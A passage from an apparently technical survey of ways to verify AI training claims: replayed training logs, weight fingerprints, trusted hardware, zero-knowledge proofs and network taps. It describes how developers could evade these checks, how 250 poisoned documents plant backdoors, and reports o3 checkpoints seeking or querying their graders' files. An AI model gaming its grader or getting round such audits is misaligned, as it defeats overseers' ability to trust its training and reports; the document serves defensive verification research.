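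Replaying on the spot avoids two problems with later audits. The verifier doesn't need a tolerance for different hardware, because the same chips run the same compiled program, and the trainer doesn't have to store a checkpoint for every update.

### Looking up a passage in the log

One of the two data hashes lets outsiders search the log. The recorder hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in a batch, where L is the length of the shortest passage that counts as a match. It uses a rolling hash, which takes little work to update when the run shifts by one token. For example, suppose tokens are single digits and the hash of three tokens is the number they form. The hash of 4, 7, 2 is 472. To move to 7, 2, 5, the recorder subtracts 400, multiplies the resulting 72 by ten and adds 5, which gives 725. The real version does the same with larger numbers and keeps only the remainder after division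 by a large prime.

A publisher can hash its own articles in the same way and look for matches. If the log is genuine, the answer is exact, whereas membership inference on a finished model gives only weak evidence about a single document. The trainer doesn't have to reveal the rest of its data. But the search finds only verbatim passages, so it would miss paraphrases and translations.

### Why a hidden change has to touch many weights

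Hashing all the weights at every update would take too long for a large model, so the recorder hashes a much smaller fingerprint of each weight matrix. It computes the fingerprint by multiplying the matrix by a fixed, narrow random matrix.

Take a row of three weights and the projection (2/7, 3/7, 6/7), which turns the row into a single number. If a trainer changes the weights by a, b and c, the number stays the same only if

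2a + 3b + 6c = 0

No change to a single weight satisfies this equation, but raising the first weight by 3 and lowering the second by 2 does. A fingerprint with l numbers per row imposes l such equations, and because the projection is random, a change can satisfy all of them only if it alters at least l + 1 weights in the row. If a row has 4,096 weights and the fingerprint is 1% as wide, l is 41, so a change that leaves the fingerprint the same has to alter at least 42 weights in the row.

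A trainer can hide a large change from the fingerprint by subtracting the part that the fingerprint would show. The remaining change affects nearly every weight, so comparing one random weight during a replay will almost certainly expose it.

A hidden change is hardest to detect when it touches as few weights as possible. If it touches 42 weights in a model with 2 billion, a replay has a 1 in 48 million chance of picking one of them. With 1% of updates replayed, the chance of detection is about 2×10⁻¹⁰. Liu and Sharma's formal bound allows for this worst case, so by itself it guarantees almost nothing. They rely on experiments to argue that such changes don't matter. In a model with 100 million weights, the changes that escaped the fingerprint had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

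They also tried to defeat the fingerprint. Starting from an honestly trained model, they changed its behaviour on chosen texts while preserving its behaviour on training text, and restricted the changes to directions the fingerprint should not register. The fingerprint still detected every altered model they report, probably because rounding errors left small traces. They tried this attack on a single small model, and a determined attacker might find a better method.

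### What the log guarantees

The completeness claim is that an honest log always passes. The soundness claim is that a model missing from the log has a negligible chance of passing as the log's final result, and that a log with k false updates passes with probability at most εᵏ, where ε depends on the kind of cheating. For false updates that alter the optimizer state or nearly all the weights, ε is about 0.99 when the recorder replays 1% of updates. For the smallest hidden changes, ε is almost exactly 1.

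The proof assumes that the recorder keeps the weights unchanged between updates, because the fingerprint alone would miss a carefully hidden change there. It also assumes that any run the trainer aborts counts as a failed verification. Otherwise a trainer could abandon any run in which the recorder chose a false update for replay. This rule is hard to apply to frontier training because hardware failures often interrupt large runs. The log would need a way to resume after a crash without giving the trainer a second try.

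The log covers only what happens after the registered starting point, so the verifier still has to check the starting weights, as in proof-of-learning.

### Tests on language models

Liu and Sharma trained language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, mostly on two H100 chips, and replayed 1% of updates. In the 2-billion-weight run, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Copying the optimizer state and writing the log took most of the extra time. When several chips share a model, some of this copying can happen while they wait for each other.

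If the overhead were the same for a run that costs $60–120 million, the log would add $11–23 million, but nobody has tested the log on thousands of chips. The overhead is larger than the slowdown Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured for deterministic training. The developer pays nearly all of the added cost. The verifier can check the log as it arrives, using one core of an ordinary processor and a fixed amount of memory.

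To test detection, the researchers secretly substituted, added or removed training sequences. When the changes were as large as those known to poison a model, checking the log exposed all three kinds of cheating almost every time, about as often as theory predicted. Choi and colleagues' memorization test, which scores only listed texts, did worse and could not reliably detect added data.

### Packing the false data into a few updates

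In these tests, the false data was spread evenly over the run. This resembles an outsider who plants documents on the web and cannot control when the model will see them. A dishonest developer chooses what goes into each batch, and the chance of detection depends on the number of altered updates, not on the number of documents:

| Altered updates | Caught if 1% are replayed | Caught if 10% are replayed | Share to replay for a 95% chance |
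|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 45% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | 1.2% |

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. They would fill less than 3% of one of the batches Meta used late in training. A developer who spreads them over 250 updates has a 92% chance of being caught, but packing them all into one update lowers that chance to 1%.

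A handful of updates can be enough to teach the model the backdoor, though a single one may not be. Souly and colleagues found that it takes more poisoned examples to teach the model when they are packed more densely into batches. In another experiment, they trained the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. After four batches, the model reliably switched from English to German when the trigger appeared. When they inserted five such batches near the end of a 143,000-batch run, the backdoor faded only slowly during the clean training that followed.

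Those five batches contained 5,120 poisoned sequences, about twenty times as many as the 250 documents. An outsider would struggle to get so many into consecutive batches, but a developer could generate them for almost nothing. If the recorder replays 1% of updates, there is a 95% chance that it misses all five altered ones. In Souly and colleagues' tests, backdoors from pre-training did not survive post-training, but a developer could alter a few post-training updates instead.

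Random replay would have to cover 45% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of five altered updates. A verifier could instead require the recorder to replay every update with an unusual loss or an unusually large change in the weights, since a batch full of poisoned text would probably produce one or the other. It could also require a replay of all the final updates, where a backdoor has the least time to fade. Replaying the last 10,000 of 1.1 million updates would add a little under 1% to the compute. Liu and Sharma did not test either rule, and a developer who knew the limits on loss and weight change could try to stay within them.

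### A recorder on the trainer's machine

The trainer controls the computer that runs the recorder. If the trainer could extract the signing key, it could sign any history. Liu and Sharma describe two ways to prevent this. Their security proof assumes that the recorder produces a cryptographic proof of its own execution. Producing that proof would be slow, so the version they timed relies on white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its owner can run it but has difficulty finding the keys inside. The security proof and the speed measurements therefore apply to different versions.

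The fast version also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, which could tamper with the functions the recorder calls. Before each call, the recorder checks that these functions have not changed. It also refuses certain risky operations. The paper describes this protection as best-effort.

Liu and Sharma tested the recorder by asking an AI agent running the Chinese model Kimi K3 to reverse-engineer a copy and produce a valid log for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. The researchers say this was not a full security audit, and a frontier developer could assign better models and a team of engineers to the task for months. An obfuscated recorder may be good enough for a public leaderboard, which is what Liu and Sharma built theirs for, but a regulator would want stronger protection.

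### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, offers such protection in hardware. The chip encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operating system never has. Schnabl and colleagues used this kind of environment to test a secret model, and a developer could run either the recorder or the whole training job inside one.

Outsiders check the environment through remote attestation. When a program starts, the chip computes a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The verifier compares this hash with the hash of the expected program. If they match and the signature is valid, a genuine chip loaded that exact program. The attestation does not show that the program is free of flaws. It also does not show that the developer gave the program the declared data, unless the program hashes the data and includes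 the result in a signed report.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence also depends on how current the list of expected hashes is and how much the verifier trusts the manufacturer's attestation service. If a manufacturer certified a false key, by mistake or under pressure from its government, a fake environment could look genuine.

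Nvidia's recent chips extend the sealed area from the main processor to the graphics processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost on a single machine with eight B200 chips:

| Model | Ordinary training step | Protected step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
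| 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The calculations ran at full speed. All the extra time came from encrypting the data that the chips send each other, and this encryption takes up a larger share of each step when 8-bit arithmetic shortens the rest. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured speed but not security.

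Other setups can be far slower. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, gave each chip a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. On four chips, protected training steps took on average 8.68 times as long as unprotected ones, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the slowest case. The chips average their gradients by passing pieces around a ring, which takes 2(N − 1) rounds for N chips. In every round, each chip has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. The software also splits the gradients into many small transfers so that chips can send some while computing others, and encryption adds a delay to each transfer. Using fewer, larger transfers reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times.

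Neither study covers a cluster of many machines. Asad and Grunseid explain that the protected mode blocks the fast route between a graphics processor's memory and the network, so data has to go through the main processor. They did not measure how much this slows training, but the slowdown could be large for a frontier run.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* avoids most of this by leaving the heavy computation, the gradients, to ordinary graphics processors outside the sealed area. A sealed main processor holds the model and optimizer state, generates the random numbers, applies the updates and recomputes a random sample of the gradients. This is close to Liu and Sharma's design, but it protects the checker with a chip instead of obfuscation. Both designs will probably miss a few altered updates because they check only a random sample.

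### Signed records for the whole pipeline

A training log covers the steps from prepared data to a set of weights. The developer also collects and filters text beforehand, and afterward fine-tunes the model, tests it and puts it into service, often with several companies involved. Software engineers who combine code from many suppliers face a similar problem, and they already have tools for signing statements about each step. The tool in-toto records who carried out which step, and Sigstore issues signing credentials and keeps a public log of signatures.

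*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this approach to machine learning. At every stage, a program records the hashes of all inputs and outputs and what happened to them, then signs the record with a key from a trusted execution environment. Each record also includes the hashes of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a model back to its datasets. A public, append-only log stores the records and the expected hashes. If someone replaces a dataset between two stages, its hash will no longer match.

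The three researchers work at Intel, which makes the hardware their prototype uses. They fine-tuned two small models with less than 8% overhead. The prototype attests only the main processor, and they note that attestation for graphics processors was still difficult to integrate.

Tan and colleagues propose a gate that uses such records to admit, quarantine or block each model before it enters a company's systems. For example, if a downloaded model has no identifiable signer and its file format can run code on loading, the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. They have planned an evaluation but not reported one. Many models come without signed records, and the gate cannot rule out backdoors.

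A developer can also sign a false list of its training data. The signature may still help a regulator later, because the developer cannot deny having made the claim. Hardware attestation adds evidence about which program ran, but a developer can still train on other data with a different program, on machines that produce no records. The verifier therefore also has to check that the deployed weights match those in the record.

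### Developers with physical access

Chipmakers designed trusted execution environments mainly for cloud customers, who want to keep their data secret from the company that runs the machines. But a developer that trains on its own cluster can open the machines and work on them for as long as it likes. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis.

SecurityWeek reports that academic researchers with physical access extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, and that these keys can also be used to undermine Nvidia's. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can forge the attestation evidence of a current Intel system.

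An attestation from a machine in the developer's building is therefore weaker evidence than one from a machine the developer cannot reach. Regulators could require developers to keep the attesting chips in rooms that nobody enters without an inspector. They could also ask for evidence that does not come from the developer's processors, such as data from network taps combined with cryptographic proofs.

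## Cryptographic proofs of training

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer publishes one hash of its dataset and another of its weights. It then computes a proof that the stated training procedure turns that data into those weights. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals neither the data nor the weights. Unlike sealed records, the proof does not depend on a chip or program in the developer's possession, and the developer would have to break the cryptography to pass off a false claim. Checking the proof takes little computation, but producing it can take thousands of times as long as the training.

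### How the proof works

1. The prover rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. The arithmetic is exact and keeps only remainders after division by a large prime p.
2. It commits to every value in the equations, including all the intermediate results.
3. The verifier picks random numbers, which the prover uses to combine the many equations into a few.
4. The prover opens its commitments at a few random points, and the verifier checks that the combined equations hold there. Random masks keep the opened values from revealing anything else.

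The earlier example of a single weight moved from 3 to 2.6, with a gradient of 4 and a learning rate of 0.1. In tenths, the old weight is w = 30, the gradient is g = 40 and the new weight is w' = 26. The step then becomes two equations:

g = 2(w − 10)

10w' = 10w − g

A real training step has trillions of such equations, most of them from matrix multiplications. If the prover claims that AB = C, the verifier can check this by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and r is (1, 2). The correct C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and both sides of the comparison give (63, 143). If the prover had written 23 instead of 22, Cr would start with 65 instead of 63. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, computing AB takes 4.4 trillion multiplications of individual numbers, and the check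 takes about 800 million. A false C passes with probability at most 1/p.

The verifier in a zero-knowledge proof has only commitments to the matrices, so it uses a related method called sumcheck. Sumcheck resembles the repeated halving in Couteau and colleagues' protocol, but there the verifier follows only one half of a disputed total and can miss an error in the other. In sumcheck, the verifier combines the two halves using a random number, so an error in either half almost certainly makes the result wrong. Twenty-four rounds reduce a sum of 16 million terms to a single number.

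Some operations in a language model, such as exponentials, are not additions or multiplications. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, handle these with a public table of allowed input–output pairs, each encoded as a number t. The prover shows that all of its own pairs s are in the table by proving, for a random β, that

Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

where mⱼ is the number of times the prover used entry j. If the table contains 2, 3 and 5 and the prover used 2, 2 and 5, both sides equal 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5). An invented value of 4 would add 1/(β + 4) to the left side, which the right side could match only by a rare coincidence.

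The prover can also replace the verifier's random numbers with hashes of its own commitments. The two parties then don't need to interact, and the proof is a file that any number of people can check.

### What the measured systems can prove

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) defined the problem and built a system for logistic regression, a simple model that weights the features of each record to predict a yes or no. They explain that standard short proofs take at least a thousand times as long to compute as the training and usually require the whole computation to fit in memory. Other researchers had earlier tried to prove the training of a linear model, but their system ran out of memory with 2,000 data points.

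Their solution combines short proofs with a technique in which the prover splits its secret values among 512 imaginary parties and simulates their joint computation. The verifier inspects the logs of a few parties chosen at random. These are too few to reveal the secrets, but a false computation would leave contradictions in many of the logs. For a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, the prover needed 70 minutes, not counting preparation it can do before it has the data.

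Ordinary training on this dataset takes about one second, while checking the proof takes 27 seconds. At this scale, the proof provides secrecy but takes more computation than retraining, so a verifier with access to the data would do better to train the model again. Srivastava and colleagues used their rounding log on the same task and needed seven seconds for training and auditing together.

For longer runs, the proof must not grow with the number of steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that achieves this by recursion. The proof for step 500 shows that step 500 was correct and that a valid proof exists for the first 499, so the verifier needs only the latest proof and can check it in 103 milliseconds however long the run was. For an image network with 10 million weights and batches of 16, computing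 the proof takes 22 minutes per step, so one pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 (3,125 steps) would take 48 days.

*zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, saves time by combining all the layers of a network into one large set of equations instead of proving each layer in turn. It reports a proving time of less than a second per training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64. Kaizen's figure also includes the time to merge each proof with the previous ones, so the two are not directly comparable.

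Proofs for larger models have so far required a shortcut in the training itself, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the addition could be the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together have about 65,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. Liao and colleagues' system, later renamed VeriLoRA, proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for one batch. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, this takes about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights.

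*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves LoRA training but connects it to a data policy. The developer commits to a list of its data sources, their licences and the processing it applied. Counters inside the proof enforce quotas, such as at most a tenth of the examples from one source. The developer can show the verifier which examples went into each batch or keep this secret.

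| System | What it trains | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | 70 min for the whole run | Under 350 MB | 27 s |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Image network, 10 million weights | 22 min per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 s |
| *zkDL*, first version | Network with 200 million weights | Under 1 min per step | Under 20 kB per step | – |
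| *zkDL*, revised version | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | Under 1 s per step | – | – |
| VeriLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | Small addition to a 13-billion-weight language model | About 250 s per step | – | – |
| Akgül and colleagues | Small addition to a language model | 17–31 s per step | 4–6 MB for the whole run | Under 0.2 s |

Proving a million steps at 250 seconds each would take about eight years. A developer that has kept the weights from every step could shorten the wait by proving many steps at once on different machines, but the total work would be the same. A run like Meta's would take far longer, because it involved 31 times as many weights, trained all of them rather than a small addition, and used batches of up to 16 million tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a frontier training run would multiply the run's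 cost by about 500,000. For a $100 million run, that comes to $50 trillion.

### Proving where training ended

One way to avoid this cost is to prove something about the final weights and ignore the steps that led to them. A 2025 method does this with a property called optimum vicinity, which means that the weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data. It applies when the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point w* and a curvature of at least μ everywhere. In that case

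distance from w to w* ≤ size of ∇L(w) / μ

The loss (w − 1)² has a curvature of 2 and its minimum at w = 1. If the gradient at the final weight is 0.02, the weight must be within 0.01 of the minimum. The prover has to prove only one gradient over the dataset, however many steps training took. Because every model that passes is close to the same point, the method also stops a developer from trying many random seeds and keeping the model it likes best. A proof of every training step would not prevent this.

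However, the verifier learns nothing about the training procedure, the order of the data or the compute used. The method also doesn't extend to deep networks, because their loss has many local minima. A gradient near zero shows only that the weights are at one of these minima or on a flat part of the loss surface.

*zkLLMPoT* applies the same idea to large language models by proving their loss on text that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. The auditor could compare the losses on texts about two groups of people to test fairness, or look for an unusually low loss on one text as a sign of memorization. Checking takes less than half a second, but the published times cover only the model's main operations, not a complete proof. Like any verified test score, the proof doesn't show which data or how much compute the developer used.

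### Exact equations and rounded arithmetic

Even with unlimited computing power, most of these systems would prove a different computation from the one the developer ran. They replace the chips' floating-point arithmetic with exact arithmetic on fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with a decimal point at an agreed position. Since small differences grow during training, a fixed-point version of a long run would end with different weights from the ones the developer sells.

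The developer could instead train in the proof's own arithmetic and release the result. Garg and colleagues estimate that this makes training about 11 times slower in their case, not counting the proof itself. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2–3%.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to write the rounding itself into the equations. In decimal numbers with three significant digits, a chip would calculate 123 × 45.6 = 5,608.8 and round it to 5,610. The prover can show this with whole numbers:

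123 × 456 = 56,088 = 561 × 100 − 12

The remainder, 12, is less than 50, so 561 is the correct rounding. A separate equation tracks the decimal point. The researchers estimate that doing the same for the binary formats of real chips takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

Rounding also rules out the random check for matrix products. A(Br) and Cr add the same numbers in different orders, so their rounded results can differ even when C is exactly what the chip produced, and the check would reject honest provers. The alternative is to prove every entry separately. For one matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, with 2,048 tokens, this takes about 5×10¹³ equations. At the proving speed the researchers assume, 1,024 graphics processors would need 14 hours.

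### A proposal to prove only samples

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving a random sample of the calculations. Their three-stage design is for pre-training dense models, which use all their weights on every token.

Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed specification of the training step. The specification stays secret. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This shows that the specification describes a program the developer can run.

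During training, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step and links the hashes in a chain. Training has to be deterministic so that a rerun reproduces these values exactly. The auditor chooses what to check only after the relevant part of the chain is fixed.

To answer a challenge, the developer loads the weights from the chosen step, reruns the calculation on its own chips and feeds the results into a proof program. The program never repeats the training step. It checks that the supplied values match the published hashes and recomputes a random sample of entries from their inputs. With 4,605 sampled entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of a matrix is

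0.99^4,605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Catching errors in 0.1% of the entries with the same certainty takes ten times as many samples. Even this larger sample has only a 0.014% chance of including a single wrong entry in a matrix with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns.

The proof can also carry a running total from step to step, such as the number of operations so far, and fail if the total exceeds a limit the developer declared in advance. A regulator could use this to enforce a compute threshold during the run.

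### Listening to the cables

All the hashes described so far come from the developer, who could publish a consistent set for a run other than the real one. So the auditor also attaches network taps, devices that hash the traffic on the cables between the developer's machines. Machines that train a model together exchange weights and gradients at every step. If the training is deterministic, the same inputs always produce the same messages, so the developer's answer to a challenge has to match what the tap recorded.

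Taps also make it easy to catch extra training on the monitored machines. If a developer declares 100,000 steps and runs 150,000, the tap will count too many exchanges, and no cryptography is needed to notice. Undeclared data takes only a little more effort. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, only a share 1/α of the steps use declared data. The chance that at least one of Q random checks finds a step with undeclared data is

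1 − (1/α)^Q

Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared data, and 49 checks give the same chance if it used 10% more than declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that enforcing a compute limit this way would cost $15,000–25,000 per run.

The taps are still largely a plan. They would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and nobody has a stable way to tell which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model, because the format depends on the communication software's settings. Taps cannot capture traffic between chips inside one machine, and they don't help with machines the auditor doesn't know about. A network card with signed software could replace a tap, but the auditor would again have to trust hardware in the developer's building.

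Hardware errors also complicate verification. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting it, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Over the 26 million chip-hours of a run like Meta's, this would happen 260 to 2,600 times. An affected step could fail a check even if the developer was honest, so a dishonest developer could blame a deliberate change on a faulty chip.

### Estimated costs

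For a $100 million run of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the developer's training costs. Most of this is the slowdown they measured for deterministic training. The rest of the total is calculation. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5–1.5%, and they suggest the following mix of challenges for a run of 100,000 steps:

| What the developer proves | Number of proofs | Estimated cost of each | Total |
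|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about 0.3% of the training budget. Baker and colleagues estimated a 500,000-fold increase, but for a different guarantee. Most of the reduction comes from leaving nearly all of the run unproved, so the result is a spot check and, like other spot checks, can easily miss small lies. Even if the auditor used all 10,000 of the cheapest proofs to compare batches with the committed dataset, it would probably miss a backdoor planted in five of the 100,000 steps.

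The estimate for a full step may also be too low. It assumes 2,048 tokens, while Meta's batches had up to 16 million. Each entry in a weight matrix's gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, so proving even one entry for a real batch would take thousands of times as many additions, unless the auditor also samples within the batch.

Currently, a full-step proof would cost 14 times as much as the average step of such a run. If the developer is willing to show the auditor its data and weights, the auditor can replay the step for much less. The proof is worth its cost when the developer will not show them, for example because the auditor works for a rival government.

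The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. This depends on solving 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in actual floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has demonstrated for a full language model. Their first target is a model with only a million weights. If even that is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

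### Training that the design leaves out

The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. In these models, a small network called a router decides which groups of weights process each token, so the calculation depends on the data and the specification cannot fix it in advance. The developer would have to commit to every routing decision and prove that the router chose the highest-scoring groups. The routing decisions also determine what data each machine sends and where, which makes it harder to match the traffic on the cables to the model.

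Existing proofs also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, receives a score for each, and trains on the results. A proof would have to show that the recorded answers came from the model at that stage of training, which requires committing to the random seeds used to generate them. It would also have to cover the scoring. If another model gives the scores, that model needs its own training proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can score the answers.

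The third gap is training spread over several data centres, because different parties may control the cables between them. The researchers say all of these gaps call for additions to the design rather than a replacement. Until someone builds those additions, a developer could have a valid proof for its pre-training and then change the model's behaviour in a later stage that no proof covers.

### What the committed data contains

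If a developer could prove every step of every training stage, the proof would settle some questions that tests on a finished model cannot. A proof that covers every step from randomly generated starting weights would show that no data outside the committed dataset went into the model. An auditor could then search the dataset for a particular book, or the developer could prove in zero knowledge that the book's text is not in it.

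But the proof does not show that the dataset matches its label. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather report. Cryptography can show that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. In the same way, a developer can fill a file called "licensed books" with pirated ones, commit to it, and produce a valid proof that it trained on that file. Akgül and colleagues' quotas have this limitation too, because they count examples by the source and licence that the developer listed.

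Further proofs about the committed data can help with some labels. Garg and colleagues note that a verifier could ask for proof that the dataset contains specific examples. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would run a public classifier on a random sample of the data inside the proof, to show, for instance, that less than 1% of it is about dangerous biology. The result is only as reliable as the classifier, and a sample would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents among billions. A classifier also can't determine whether a book was licensed, because a pirated copy has the same text as a licensed one. An auditor has to check the contract or ask the publisher.

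## Claims about objectives and hidden behaviour

Developers also make claims about what they trained a model to do. Suppose a developer says that it trained a coding assistant to write correct programs, using a grader that runs each program against a set of tests. This can mean three things:

- Code: the developer ran this grader, and its scores determined the training updates.
- Reward: the grader gives high scores to programs that do what the user asked, and only to those.
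- Goal: the finished assistant aims to write correct programs, even when nothing is grading it.

A replay of training steps or a cryptographic proof can confirm the code claim. The reward claim depends on what the tests check, so someone has to inspect the tests. The goal claim does not follow from the other two, because an assistant that aims only to pass tests could earn the same scores as one that aims to write correct programs.

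The code claim is especially uninformative for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, because the loss is almost always next-token prediction error and the data determines which behaviour the training encourages.

### Replaying reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the first answer counts as +0.75 and the others as −0.25. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the scores.) One false score therefore changes how all four answers affect the model. As *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains, a variant called DAPO skips questions whose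 answers all pass or all fail, so false scores can also change which questions the model trains on.

Because the model generates these answers during training, a replay has to reproduce them too. For each answer, or rollout, the verifier needs the question, the model's weights when it wrote the answer, the random seed, the sampling settings and the output of every tool the model used. A web search may return something different a month later, so the developer has to record the results, and the verifier has to trust that record or find another source for the results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that some methods compare the model with a frozen earlier version and ignore tokens whose probability has already moved too far. A proof would have to identify the earlier version and check which tokens the update ignored.

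Until recently, even reproducing the sampling was difficult. Software that runs language models processes requests in batches and chooses its kernels by batch size. Different kernels round differently, and a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then the rest of the answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K. When a trainer recomputed the probabilities of its own rollouts, they matched bit for bit on between 1.0% and 47.7% of the tokens.

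*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one of the first fixes, a set of kernels published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Another team cut this loss to about 34% and extended the method to reinforcement learning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports removing the differences that arise when the software for generating answers splits a model across chips differently from the training software.

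Detent, from Xin's group, keeps the fast kernels and holds constant only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is used. With it, seeded rollouts from models as large as Llama-3.1-70B could be reproduced exactly, even in different batches. Generating them took 3% more time per token, and a full training step took up to 18% more. Developers have their own reason to accept this slowdown. In one test with 16-bit arithmetic, a GRPO run collapsed with the standard software but stayed stable with Detent.

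A verifier may be able to check a model's answers without generating them again. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights on answers generated by outside contributors' machines, which it did not trust. Each machine committed to the model's internal values at every 32nd token. A validator checked these commitments by feeding the finished answer through the model in one pass, which was up to 100 times faster than generating it token by token. A fixed formula assigned the questions, so contributors could not pick easy ones. To stop them from cutting answers short, the validator also checked that the model had given the end marker a probability above 10%.

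These checks protect the developer from its contributors, since the company's own training machines and validators are trusted by design. An auditor could apply them to a developer's records, but they would not detect a developer that generated ten answers to each question and kept the one that best suited a hidden purpose, because the model really did generate that answer. Exact replay from a seed the developer had committed to would expose the selection.

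As of December 2026, no published work appears to verify a whole reinforcement-learning run against a dishonest developer. Existing methods cover rollouts and, more recently, scores. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a score came from a committed reward model (a model trained to rate answers). For reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to make and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Proving all the scores in a run with a million scored answers, one at a time, would take 1.6 to 6.5 years, and proving a random 1% would take 6 to 24 days.

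The proof covers a fixed-point version of the reward model, which agreed with the original on 93.5–99% of comparisons between two answers. The proof doesn't cover the software's conversion of text into numbers, which needs a separate check.

### Inspecting what the grader rewards

Liao and colleagues say that their proof does not show that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. The same limitation applies to simple graders. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains AI agents with a program that checks their actions against written rules. It warns that such a reward is exact "with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent". Before training, the researchers ran the untrained model's actions through the program to look for legitimate actions that it wrongly refused, and found some in banking, travel and office tasks. In the training data, the program had marked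 71 successful attempts as rule violations, including 26 wrongful refusals that a perfect replay would have reproduced.

An auditor can read a program like this line by line, but has to test a reward model, for example with pairs of answers that differ only in length or flattery. The auditor also has to inspect the environment the model works in, because even sound grading tests reward the wrong thing if the model can read or change them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model looked for the grader's files or queried the grader in up to a third of attempts on some tasks.

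Reviewing a random sample of high-scoring rollouts could reveal both kinds of flaw. If 1% of these rollouts earned their scores by cheating, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that cheated. The reviewer still has to recognize the cheating, which becomes more difficult as tasks get harder.

### What the model learned

A model that tries to satisfy its grader and a model that tries to do what its developer wants behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders:

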